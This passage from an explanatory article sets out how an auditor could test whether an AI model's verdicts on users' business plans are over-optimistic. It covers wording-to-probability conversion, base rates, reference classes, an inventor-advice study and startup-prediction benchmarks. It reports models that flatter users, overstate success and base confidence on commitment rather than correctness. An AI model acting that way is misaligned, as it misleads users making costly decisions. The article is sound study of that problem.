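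The model may also base its number on the verdict it has already given instead of on the merits of the plan. In a similar follow-up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models rated from 0 to 100 how likely their own answers were to be correct, and the ratings reflected commitment to an answer more than its correctness. A model that has just praised Dana's company might likewise give a percentage that matches its praise. Asking in a new conversation would avoid this, but the number would then be even less connected to the answer that Dana read.

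The form of the question also matters. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models rated their confidence that their own prediction code dealt with a particular source of distortion. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when offered categories. The two questions were also worded differently, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

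### Having a second model rate the answer

An auditor can instead give the assistant's answer to another model and ask what chance of success it conveys. This works on old conversations and costs little per answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring the confidence in a sentence's tone from 0 to 100 without using outside knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives several models examples that people have rated, then averages the models' ratings.

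A response can sound confident without implying that a plan is likely to succeed. "I am absolutely certain that this is a long shot" should score close to 100 for confidence, but it conveys a very low chance of success. "You should definitely try this" is also confident and may convey no forecast. An auditor would have to ask the rater specifically about the plan's chance of success, and allow the answer that the text contains no forecast.

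The rater's own opinion can still affect the probability it assigns. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that many models convert phrases to probabilities much as people do on average, but confuse the speaker's uncertainty about a statement with their own. A rater that gives most startups a low chance of success might read "strong idea" as 40% when Dana would read it as 70%, which would hide over-prediction. A rater as optimistic as the assistant would make the opposite error.

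One precaution is to hide the plan from the rater and show only the encouragement, such as "this is a strong idea, and the timing is good". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) similarly tests probability words without any speaker or statement. But hiding the plan also removes context that human readers use.

### Looking up what the words mean to people

For decades, psychologists have asked people what chance they attach to words such as "likely". An auditor can find these phrases in an answer, look up their average values and combine them. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists medians from one survey, including 80% for "very good chance", 70% for "likely" and "probably", 60% for "better than even" and 10% for "little chance". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several studies into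 a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. If an answer contains several phrases, they take the mean of their values.

The method is transparent, and anyone can repeat it. But a verdict like "strong idea, good timing" contains no probability phrase to look up. An auditor could survey people about "strong", "promising" and "brilliant", but meanings would still shift with the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher chance when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. "Likely" may therefore convey less than 70% to a reader who knows that few startups succeed. Readers also differ from one another, and the survey's spread around "likely" is about 11 percentage points.

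Models may also use the phrases differently from people. When Duan and colleagues used the values people give the phrases to score GPT-4o's answers to a set of maths problems, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. They then wrote an algorithm that gives each phrase the value that best predicts whether the model's answers are correct.

Setting a verdict's probability from observed success rates is useful for deciding how far to trust a model, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit. In the previous section, 25% of the users who heard the strongest verdict succeeded. If the auditor set the value of that verdict to 25%, the predicted and actual rates would automatically match, and the audit would show no over-prediction. The conversion has to reflect what the words convey to users, regardless of how their plans turn out.

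### Measuring the forecast that a reader makes

The most direct method is to show people the answer and ask for a forecast. In Dana's case, readers would estimate the company's chance of surviving for five years after reading its description, then estimate again after reading the assistant's answer. The second estimate is the implied probability for those readers, and the difference between the two shows how much the answer changed their forecast. Without the first estimate, an auditor might blame the assistant for optimism that the readers already had.

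This approach follows the definition of "linguistic calibration" that Band and colleagues proposed. They treat the reader as part of the forecasting system. Let f(x, z) be the chance that a reader gives to an event x after reading a text z, and let Y be 1 if the event happens. The model that wrote the text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

P(Y = 1 | f(x, z) = p) = p

for every p. This is ordinary calibration, applied to the reader's forecast. The words themselves need no fixed values.

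Band and colleagues also trained a model to meet this standard. They first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then rewarded it when a simulated reader answering a related question gave the right answer a high probability. Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with this model than with versions trained only to be factually correct, and the model was at least as accurate. But most of the questions were trivia, so the researchers had the answers immediately, while an auditor might wait five years to learn what became of Dana's company.

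Later work often checks a model's wording against the model's own confidence instead of a reader's forecast. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures this confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and seeing how often its answers conflict. Leading models typically score 0.5–0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means wording and confidence are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. But a model that praised Dana's plan every time would count as confident, and its strong wording would match that confidence even if the plan were hopeless.

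Readers also respond to more than a verdict's wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. The participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, the probability it had assigned to its answer. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations of exam answers. Between a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4o's internal confidence was higher for the right one 78% of the time. Participants who read its explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

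In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, as it should. Longer explanations raised it but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate. The models are old, but the effect of length comes from how people read, so a five-paragraph answer that calls Dana's idea "strong" may well convey a higher chance than the word alone, even though a table of phrases would give both the same value.

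With the reader method, the difficulty is choosing the readers. Band and colleagues told theirs to ignore what they already knew, which isolates what the text conveys. Dana will not ignore prior knowledge, and may want the praise to be true or may discount it, as participants did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The best readers would be people with plans of their own, who estimate their chance of success before and after asking the assistant. They are harder to recruit than strangers, so an auditor might have them read a sample of answers, have a model rate the rest, and correct for the model's errors.

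### How the conversion changes the result

Of the 5,500 expected successes in the main example, 4,200 came from the 6,000 users who heard 70%. Suppose that the assistant had in fact used words, that the auditor had converted the strongest verdict to 70%, and that readers took it to mean 50%. Those users then account for only 3,000 expected successes, and the total falls to 4,300. If the 40% and 10% for the weaker verdicts are right, the total depends on the strongest verdict as follows:

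| Chance that the strongest verdict conveyed | Expected successes | Observed / expected (2,000 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,500 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 4,300 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 3,100 | 0.65 |
| 11.7% | 2,000 | 1 |

At 50%, the average forecast is still too high, by 23 percentage points instead of 35. The correlation between the plans' outcomes now matters more in judging whether luck could explain the gap. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two plans, z goes from −7.7 to −4.8, which is still much too far from zero for ordinary luck to explain. With a correlation of 0.1, z goes from −2.4 to −1.5, and a bad year could plausibly explain the gap.

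The auditor can show that the assistant was too encouraging without converting its verdicts exactly. As the last row of the table shows, the average forecast is too high if the strongest verdict conveyed more than about 12%, and it would be hard to argue that "this is a strong idea" conveys less than that. If 4,000 of the users had succeeded, the break-even value would have been 45%, and the assistant would have been too encouraging if "strong" meant 70% but too cautious if it meant 40%.

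## Choosing the success rate to compare with

The main example assumed that 20% of the users succeeded. An auditor who has not tracked the users' outcomes has to take a success rate from published statistics. For new American businesses, those rates range from about 2% to 78%, depending on what counts as success and how long the business has had to achieve it.

The most familiar figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks how many new businesses stay open. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year* uses the bureau's data up to March 2025 to calculate failure rates after one, five and ten years. Fairlie (2026), in *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States*, gives the same one-year figure. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* covers an earlier stage, projecting that 27,867 of the 501,609 business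 applications from October 2026 will lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters. Venture-capital researchers use a much stricter standard than any of these.

| What counts as success | Which businesses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Still open after one year | Opened in the year to March 2024 | 77.9% |
| Still open after five years | Opened in the year to March 2020 | 51.4% |
| Still open after ten years | Opened in the year to March 2015 | 34.7% |
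| Has a payroll within four quarters | Business applications of October 2026 (projection) | 5.6% |
| A very large outcome, such as a sale for hundreds of millions of dollars | Startups at their founding, in a venture-capital dataset | 1.9% |

In the main example, the assistant's forecasts averaged 55%. They look almost perfectly calibrated against the five-year survival rate, but about 29 times too optimistic against the venture-capital rate.

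The right rate depends on what someone is trying to decide. A clinic that wants to know whether Dana's software will still have a supplier in five years needs a survival rate. Dana is deciding whether to leave a steady job, which depends more on income. *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) compared the earnings of self-employed American men in the 1980s with what they could have expected as employees. After ten years in business, the median owner earned 35% less. The data are old, and the true gap may be smaller because owners often under-report their income. But a ten-year survival rate would count all of those businesses as successes. The 1.9% rate is relevant to an investor, but it would count a company that paid Dana well for twenty years as a failure.

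"This is a strong idea" could refer to any of these definitions. The auditor has to choose one and use it for both the readers' estimates and the base rate. For example, if readers estimate the chance that Dana's company will be open in five years, the base rate has to be a five-year survival rate.

### What the survival figures count

The survival figures leave out many businesses like Dana's. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, a business counts as born when it first reports having employees. Fairlie points out that most self-employed owners have none. If Dana works alone and never sets up a payroll, her business will not appear in the data.

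The bureau also counts individual places of business, called establishments, rather than firms, so it records a chain's new branch as a birth. This probably matters little in the first year, because establishments and firms have historically had very similar survival rates, as Fairlie notes.

The earliest failures are also missing. The bureau counts businesses each March, and *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (Utah Department of Workforce Services, 2025) explains that the data include only businesses that survived to their first March. A shop that opened in June and closed in January is never counted. If one in ten new businesses closed that early (an invented figure), the true five-year survival rate would be about 46% instead of 51.4%.

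Older studies often counted a change of owner as a failure. A US Department of Commerce study found that 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within four and a half years. Researchers who tracked businesses through the Yellow Pages found that only 50% had disappeared after five years. The samples also differed, but a founder who sells the business at a profit counts as a failure in the first study and may well count as a success in the second.

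The date of the figures usually matters less. In Fairlie's figures, the one-year survival rate was 75.2% at its low point in 2009, 79.4% in 2019 and 77.9% in 2025. The national five-year rate hardly changed between the two most recent groups of businesses, and was 51.6% for the group that opened a year earlier (Axios, 2025). Rates in single states can change faster. LendingTree's figures imply that Florida's five-year survival rate was 49.5% in March 2025, and WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports the drop a year later.

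### One plan, many reference classes

Even with a fixed definition of success, Dana's plan belongs to many groups with different success rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A company that sells packaged software is in the information sector, which has a five-year survival rate of 45.7%, according to LendingTree. If Dana wrote custom software for each clinic instead, the company would be in professional and technical services, where the rate is 50.8%. Across all industries, the five-year rate is 57.1% in Pennsylvania and 42.2% in Washington State. Washington has the worst five-year rate in the country but also the best one-year rate, 82.5%, although the two figures describe businesses that opened in different years.

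The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest of all contains only Dana's company, which has no history. If Dana could find 30 earlier companies that sold scheduling software to vets, and 14 of them had survived, the survival rate would be 47%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

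Auditing the assistant's average encouragement avoids part of the problem, because it requires only the overall success rate for the people who asked, not the right reference class for each user.

Planners often don't look at past cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) distinguish two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view thinks about the plan itself, including its steps, its strengths and the obstacles that come to mind, while someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar plans turned out.

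Kahneman was once on a team writing a school course on decision-making. Every member estimated that it would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all needed at least seven years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams when making the first estimate, but it was still in the same range as everyone else's.

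An assistant may have read many company survival statistics and still judge Dana's company only by the pitch. It should start with the base rate and then adjust for the details. Having two interested clinics is better than having none, but such details should move the forecast only as far as they have distinguished successes from failures in the past.

### How owners rate their own chances

Business owners were very optimistic long before AI assistants existed. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become owners, "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" About two-thirds had started their business, and most of the rest had bought it. They answered on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and the average was 8.1. Of these owners, 81% gave themselves at least 7 chances in 10, and 33% gave themselves 10.

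On average, the owners gave "any business like yours" only 5.9 chances in 10 of succeeding. Sixty-eight percent rated their own business above similar ones, and 5% rated it below. Their optimism was almost unrelated to their preparation. Cooper and colleagues found that nine factors earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained only 1% of the variation in the odds the owners gave.

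The size of the error depends on the reference class. Cooper and colleagues compared the answers with a success rate of at most 50%, because earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last five years under the same owner. But the median respondent had already been in business for a year. At today's rates, a business that has survived its first year has about a 66% chance of reaching its fifth (51.4 divided by 77.9). That is still well below 81%, but the gap is half as large as it is with 50%.

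The choice of base rate also determines whether the owners gave more strong verdicts than could be right. With a base rate of 50%, at most 71% of owners could have had a 7 in 10 chance or better, so some of the 81% who claimed one must have been wrong. With a base rate of 66%, the limit is 94%, so all of the 81% could have been right.

The survey did not define "succeeding" or set a date for it, so no published rate matches it exactly. Comparing each owner's answer about their own business with their answer about similar businesses is more convincing, because the owner presumably meant the same thing by "succeeding" in both. Even so, when answering about similar businesses, the owners may have been thinking of ones that close within months, which theirs had not done.

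In a later study, *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, Cassar (2010) followed Americans from an earlier stage, when they were still trying to start a business. They overestimated their chance of getting it running, and those who succeeded overestimated their future sales. People who had prepared financial projections overestimated sales by more, as Kahneman and Lovallo would expect if projections encourage the inside view.

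An assistant that adopted its users' own estimates would therefore be far too optimistic, even if it added no praise. An owner who puts their chance of success at 81% would find a verdict that conveys a 55% chance discouraging, even though 55% may still be much too high.

### Who asks an assistant

Cooper and colleagues' respondents already owned a business. People who consult an assistant may be months away from starting one, or only curious, and the published rates are of little use for estimating their chances. *Success and risk factors in the pre-startup phase* notes that many people who try to start a business never do. Researchers have rarely studied these people, partly because no register lists them.

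The Census Bureau's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If 5.6% of business applications lead to a business with a payroll, and 51.4% of those businesses survive for five years, then about 2.9% of applications lead to an employer that is still open after five years. That standard is too harsh for many applicants, who never planned to hire anyone and may do well alone. But applying is already a more serious step than asking a chatbot a question.

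The auditor also has to decide how to count plans that never start. "Clinics will buy this" is a forecast about what happens if Dana builds the software, so it can be tested only against plans that go ahead. "You will make this work" would also be wrong if Dana lost interest. If Dana drops the idea because the assistant pointed out a strong competitor, counting that as a failure would penalize the assistant for good advice.

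Encouragement may change who starts a business. *Success and risk factors in the pre-startup phase* found that perceived market risk helped predict whether people started or gave up. An assistant that made markets look safer might persuade people with weaker plans to go ahead, which would lower the success rate among those who start.

Online courses show how strongly commitment can affect a base rate. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined open courses that Harvard and MIT had offered on edX. In 2017–18, about 3% of all participants completed their course, compared with 46% of those who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate. If someone asks an assistant "Will I finish this course?", a forecast of 40% is slightly low for a paying student and more than ten times too high for a typical participant. Forecasts about courses are otherwise much easier to check than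 forecasts about companies, because "finished" has a clear meaning and the platform knows the result within months.

Selection can also raise the success rate. People who ask an assistant for a second opinion may be more careful than average or have done more research. Since official statistics don't record who consulted an assistant, the auditor has to find out how these people differ and adjust for it.

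### Adjusting the rate for the people who asked

The usual adjustment is reweighting. The auditor divides founders into groups, finds the success rate for each, and weights the rates by each group's share of the askers instead of its share of all founders. Suppose that experienced founders succeed 35% of the time and first-time founders 12% of the time, and that 30% of the askers are experienced. (All these figures are invented.) The base rate for the askers is then

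0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 12% = 10.5% + 8.4% = 18.9%.

If the published statistics covered equal numbers of both kinds of founder, they would show a success rate of 23.5%, 4.6 percentage points too high for this audience.

Reweighting corrects only for differences that the auditor has measured. First-time founders who ask an assistant may still be better or worse than other first-time founders. The comparison therefore tests two hypotheses at once: that the verdicts are calibrated, and that the reference class fits the people who asked. Let m be the mean implied probability, b the success rate of the reference class, and a the askers' true success rate, which the auditor doesn't know. Then

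m − b = (m − a) + (a − b).

The auditor sees only the gap on the left-hand side. The first term on the right is over-prediction and the second is the error in the reference class, and either could produce a large gap. A gap of zero doesn't prove calibration. For example, an assistant with an average forecast of 51% matches the national five-year survival rate, but if only 30% of its users' companies last that long, it over-predicts by 21 points.

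What the auditor can do is report how different the askers would have to be for the verdicts to be right. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. In the example, there are two simple ways to explain a gap. More of the askers might be experienced than the auditor thought, or the first-time founders among them might be unusually good:

| Mean implied probability | Share of experienced founders that would explain it (measured: 30%) | Or success rate of first-time founders that would explain it (published: 12%) |
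|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 57% | 20.7% |
| 35% | 100% | 35% |
| 55% | Impossible | 63.6% |

A forecast of 20% is easy to explain. No mix of first-time and experienced founders can explain the 55% in the main example, because even experienced founders succeed only 35% of the time. Even if every experienced founder who asked succeeded, the first-time founders would still need to succeed about 36% of the time, three times the published rate. Anyone defending that assistant has to argue that its users are far better than other founders in some way the auditor missed.

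The 25% row is harder to judge. The share of experienced founders would have to be nearly double the measured one. That is possible if the auditor guessed the share from a few conversations, but not if a large random sample of users answered a question about their past companies. First-time founders could also conceivably have a 20.7% success rate, if the more careful ones are those who ask. The auditor therefore can't yet say whether the assistant is too encouraging. The auditor also has to choose the reference class before anyone sees the verdicts, because published rates range from 1.9% to 77.9%, and almost any assistant could pass or fail depending on which is used.

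## Audits with known outcomes: human advisers and language models

An auditor who learns how each plan turned out doesn't need to take a success rate from published statistics. The fullest such audit examined human advisers at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario. The centre's Inventor's Assistance Program evaluated more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000 and told inventors whether their product was worth developing. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) compared the program's advice with the outcomes of 559 ideas.

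The inventors were serious enough about their ideas to pay a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and by then had spent an average of C$6,625 of their own money on development. Each filled in a questionnaire and could add sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, searched databases, looked up a few similar ideas in the program's library of past reviews, and assessed the idea on 37 "cues", including technical feasibility, existing competition, likely profit and the prospects for patent protection. The analyst rated each cue very good, moderate or critically flawed.

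The analyst then used judgement, not a formula, to give the idea an overall grade from A to E. Colleagues met to discuss the case and agree on the final grade. A review took five to seven hours. Analysts avoided personal contact with the inventor because they thought the service was valuable as an impartial outside view.

Researchers telephoned a random sample of past clients to learn the outcomes, and 1,091 of the 1,465 they reached gave usable answers. The interviewers asked whether the inventor had ever started to sell the invention or a later version of it. Any sales counted as success. The program had changed its grading system in July 1989, so Åstebro and Koehler used only the 559 ideas submitted between then and the end of 1993. Sixty of them had reached the market.

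| Grade | Advice to the inventor | Ideas | Share of all ideas | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 5% | 71% |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 7% | 24% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 15% | 20% |
| D | Doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 61% | 4% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 12% | 1% |

Weighting each success rate by the share of ideas with that grade gives back the base rate, as it must:

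0.05 × 71% + 0.07 × 24% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.61 × 4% + 0.12 × 1% ≈ 11%.

If the program had told inventors these percentages instead of letters, its forecasts for this group would have been perfectly calibrated.

The grades ranked the ideas well. If you picked one idea at random from those that reached the market and one from those that didn't, the marketed idea had the better grade 81% of the time (counting ties as half). Among ideas that reached the market, the median return also fell with the grade, from 26% for an A or B to −13.2% for a C and −28.5% for a D. The study's measure of success, reaching the market, is therefore a low bar, since the typical inventor who took a C idea to market lost money.

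### From grades to probabilities

Åstebro and Koehler treated an A, B or C as a prediction that the idea would reach the market, and a D or E as a prediction that it wouldn't. Of the 148 ideas rated A, B or C, 103 failed, while only 15 of the 411 rated D or E succeeded. The program's predictions were correct for 79% of the ideas. Predicting failure for every idea would have been correct for 89%, but it would have missed all 60 successes.

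A calibration curve requires percentages, and the analysts had never given any. Åstebro and Koehler therefore fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They used the cue ratings to predict whether the analysts would give an idea at least a C. With only ten of the cues, the formula matched the analysts' decision on 503 of the 559 ideas. Åstebro and Koehler then treated the formula's percentage for each idea as the analysts' implied probability of success. The resulting curve was below the diagonal and flatter than it, so the implied probabilities were too high on average and too extreme.

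This conversion is the weakest step in the study. The formula estimates the chance that analysts would give an idea at least a C, which isn't necessarily the chance they thought it had of reaching the market. Percentages from a logistic regression average to the actual share of positive cases, and here 148 of 559 ideas, or 26.5%, got at least a C. That is substantial over-prediction compared with a success rate of 10.7%. But if Åstebro and Koehler had counted only an A or B as a prediction of success, the average would have been 11.8%, and almost all of the average over-prediction would have disappeared.

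A lot depends on what a C meant. It was a recommendation to go ahead and expect modest returns, which could be good advice for a cheap part-time project with a 20% chance of success. The senior analyst also said, before seeing the results, that the program expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which is inconsistent with expecting a quarter of them to succeed.

Åstebro and Koehler's explanation is that the analysts took what Kahneman and Lovallo call the inside view. The analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones and judged its strengths, but the process didn't require them to consider how rarely ideas succeed. The senior analyst's remark doesn't rule this out, since Kahneman's curriculum expert also knew the relevant figures and left them out of the forecast. Someone would have had to ask the inventors what chance of success they thought a C meant to settle the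 question.

The evidence for the explanation is better when the same conversion applies to both sides of a comparison. Åstebro and Koehler split the ideas by how uncertain the analysts had judged their demand and development to be. About 15% of the 358 more predictable ideas reached the market, compared with under 4% of the 201 less predictable ones. The implied probabilities were lower for the less predictable ideas, but not by enough, and the curve for those ideas was flatter.

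An adviser who ranks ideas well can keep the same process and, with little extra work, look up each grade in a table of past success rates, so that an inventor with a B is told that 24% of past B ideas succeeded. The table needs enough cases, though. The 71% success rate for an A comes from only 28 ideas, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 53% and 85%.

### The later sample, and inventors who carried on

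Such a table can also go out of date. A second telephone survey covered clients from 1994 to 2001 and produced complete data on 465 ideas, of which 40 had reached the market. By then the program was giving far more Ds:

| Grade | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0% |
| B | 36 | 17% |
| C | 38 | 21% |
| D | 383 | 7% |
| E | 6 | 0% |

Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the experts were still forecasting accurately, because 81% of their predictions were right. That figure overstates the experts' skill, because when only 9% of ideas succeed, an adviser can be right most of the time by saying no to nearly everyone. The experts had given an A, B or C to 45 of the 60 successes in the first sample, but to only 14 of the 40 in the second. The counts in the table also imply that a successful idea had a better grade than an unsuccessful one only 60% of the time in the second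 sample, down from 81% in the first. Guessing would achieve 50%.

The program over-predicted success by less over the same period, but it also became worse at telling good ideas from bad. It predicted success for 16% of the ideas, by Åstebro and Koehler's conversion, and 9% succeeded. An audit of an AI assistant could become outdated in the same way whenever its developer updated the model.

Some ideas may have failed because the program told their inventors to stop. Åstebro and Koehler rely on an earlier analysis by Åstebro and Chen, who estimated how much the advice changed an idea's chance of reaching the market after allowing for its quality. They found that inventors' efforts mostly followed the quality of the idea, and that the advice had a rather small effect. However, the program didn't assign grades at random, so this result depends on how accurately the analysis estimated quality.

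Other inventors carried on after a D or an E, and a few of them sold something. These were 15 inventors in the first sample and 26 in the second, or 3.6% and 6.7% of everyone with those grades. The success rate among those who persisted must have been higher, because the totals also include inventors who took the advice and stopped. But the median return of −28.5% for a D suggests that most of those who sold something would have been better off stopping too. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, by Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, examines the role of cognitive biases in such decisions.

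### Language models that judge startups

Researchers have given language models a similar task, using companies whose outcomes were already known. Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024), in *SSFF*, gave GPT-4o information about the founders of 50 startups and a description of under 100 words for each company. Ten of the startups had succeeded, meaning they had reached a valuation of more than $500 million.

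Wang and colleagues report two standard measures. Recall is the share of actual successes that the model predicted, and GPT-4o's recall was 100%. Precision is the share of predicted successes that did succeed, and GPT-4o's precision was 21.28%. Together they reveal how many successes it predicted. All ten successful firms were among them, so the total was

10 / 0.2128 = 47.

GPT-4o therefore predicted success for 47 of the 50 firms (94%), but only 10 (20%) succeeded. It correctly predicted failure for the other three. This is consistent with the reported accuracy of 26%, since 10 correct predictions of success and 3 of failure make 13 out of 50. With a base rate of 20%, at most 20 of the 50 firms could have had a 50% or better chance of success.

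Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o trusted the founders' claims too much, although they didn't test this by changing the claims. They also built a system that combined several model "analysts" with web searches and statistical models, and warned it that few startups succeed. The best version over-predicted less, but it still predicted success for 33 firms when only ten in the sample succeeded. Nine of its 33 predictions were correct. The precision figures are very rough because the sample had so few successes.

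A much larger test, VCBench, appeared in 2025. In it, a model reads the anonymized career histories of 9,000 American founders and predicts which of them succeeded. Success means an outcome on the scale of a sale or stock-market listing worth more than $500 million within eight years. The designers included extra successes to make the results more stable, so 9% of the founders in the benchmark succeeded, compared with a real rate of about 1.9%, the venture-capital figure from the previous section.

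The models differed enormously in how often they predicted success. The last two columns below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Share of founders it predicted would succeed (9% did) | Precision if only 1.9% succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 26% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5% | 7.4% |
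| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 18.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted more than five times the true number of successes, and GPT-5 predicted less than a tenth of it. GPT-4o's results are the most surprising. It predicted success for 94% of the firms in Wang and colleagues' test and 5% of the founders in VCBench, although both tests set the bar at around $500 million. The tests used different prompts, samples and files. Wang and colleagues included a description of the startup, while VCBench gives only the founder's education and career. If the descriptions caused the gap, a user's enthusiastic pitch could greatly affect a model's prediction, but neither test shows whether they did.

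### How precision depends on the success rate

The last column of the table needs some explanation. A model's precision depends on how common success is, even if the model treats every founder exactly as before. Let b be the base rate, r the recall, and f the share of failures that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

GPT-4o picks 16.2% of the founders who succeed (r) and, by calculation, 3.9% of those who fail (f). At VCBench's 9% success rate, 10,000 founders would include 900 successes and 9,100 failures. GPT-4o would pick about 146 of the successes and 355 of the failures, so 29% of its picks would succeed. If only 1.9% of founders succeed, the 10,000 would include 190 successes and 9,810 failures. At the same rates, GPT-4o would pick about 31 of the successes and 383 of the failures, so only about 7% of its picks would succeed.

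Without this adjustment, a model can look several times better than it is. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports a precision of 25.1% on VCBench for a simple statistical model and describes the model as roughly 13 times better than the average venture-capital fund. That figure seems to come from dividing 25.1% by the real-world base rate of 1.9%, even though 9% of founders in the benchmark succeed. After the adjustment, the precision is about 6.2%, a little over three times the base rate.

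The companies that leading venture-capital firms pick succeed at about 2.9 times the base rate, compared with an adjusted figure of 3.9 times for GPT-4o. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better investor, because investors can choose only among the founders who approach them and accept their money. The adjustment also assumes that r and f stay the same, which requires the failures in the benchmark to resemble failures in general.

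All the models in the table are now at least a year old, and systems built for the task lead the leaderboard. In April 2026, *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) listed F0.5 scores of 36.6%, 34.0% and 28.1% for three of these systems. F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving precision more weight. GPT-4o had scored 25.1%.

A single rule did about as well as some of these systems. Ihlamur predicted success for every founder who had previously sold a company or taken one public, and scored 28.9% on part of the data. A language model that read the profiles without any training examples scored 12.7% in the same comparison. However, 84% of the successful founders had no such history, and Ihlamur could hardly tell them apart from those who failed. For most founders, an honest forecast from this information would be close to the base rate. The leaderboard scores only yes-or-no picks, so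 a forecast like that earns no credit.

### Forecasts given as percentages

In other tests, models give percentages, which an auditor can compare directly with the success rate. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) used launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and others vote on them. The models estimated the chance that the company behind a launch would raise a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment, within 18 months. Only 0.78% of launches led to one, a figure included in the prompt.

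The average forecast was 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.5% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older model was somewhat too optimistic and the newer ones somewhat too pessimistic, but all three were within about one percentage point of the truth. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that training may have over-corrected the newer models for overconfidence, but they didn't test this. A simple logistic regression ranked the launches better than the models did. The models' averages may have been close mainly because they used the base rate in the prompt, which Dana is unlikely to include when asking about scheduling software.

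Without such a hint, errors can be large. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Solving nine open problems is remarkable mathematics, but it is about a sixth of what the model forecast. Its ranking of the problems was much better. When a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate 71% of the time. Like the inventors' advisers, the model could tell better prospects from worse ones but overrated nearly all of them.

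Models can also be too pessimistic. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) covers forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%.

These two results fit Åstebro and Koehler's theory, which predicts that people who neglect base rates will be too optimistic when success is rare and too pessimistic when it is common. But two tests on very different subjects aren't enough to establish that models make the same mistake. If they do, they would be too optimistic when asked about new businesses, at least when success means something rare.

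### Optimism about share prices

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o was optimistic about stocks even with no user to flatter. The researchers selected 100 months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks in each month. They showed GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock, without the company's name, and asked it to predict the next month's return.

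GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.2% a month, and actual returns averaged 1.15%. Compounded over a year, those rates come to about 30% and 15%. The 10,000 cases come from only 100 months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so luck could explain more of the gap than if the cases were independent. But the forecasts were also well above 1.4%, the average of the past returns GPT-4o had just been given. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the optimism to GPT-4o's tendency not to forecast negative returns.

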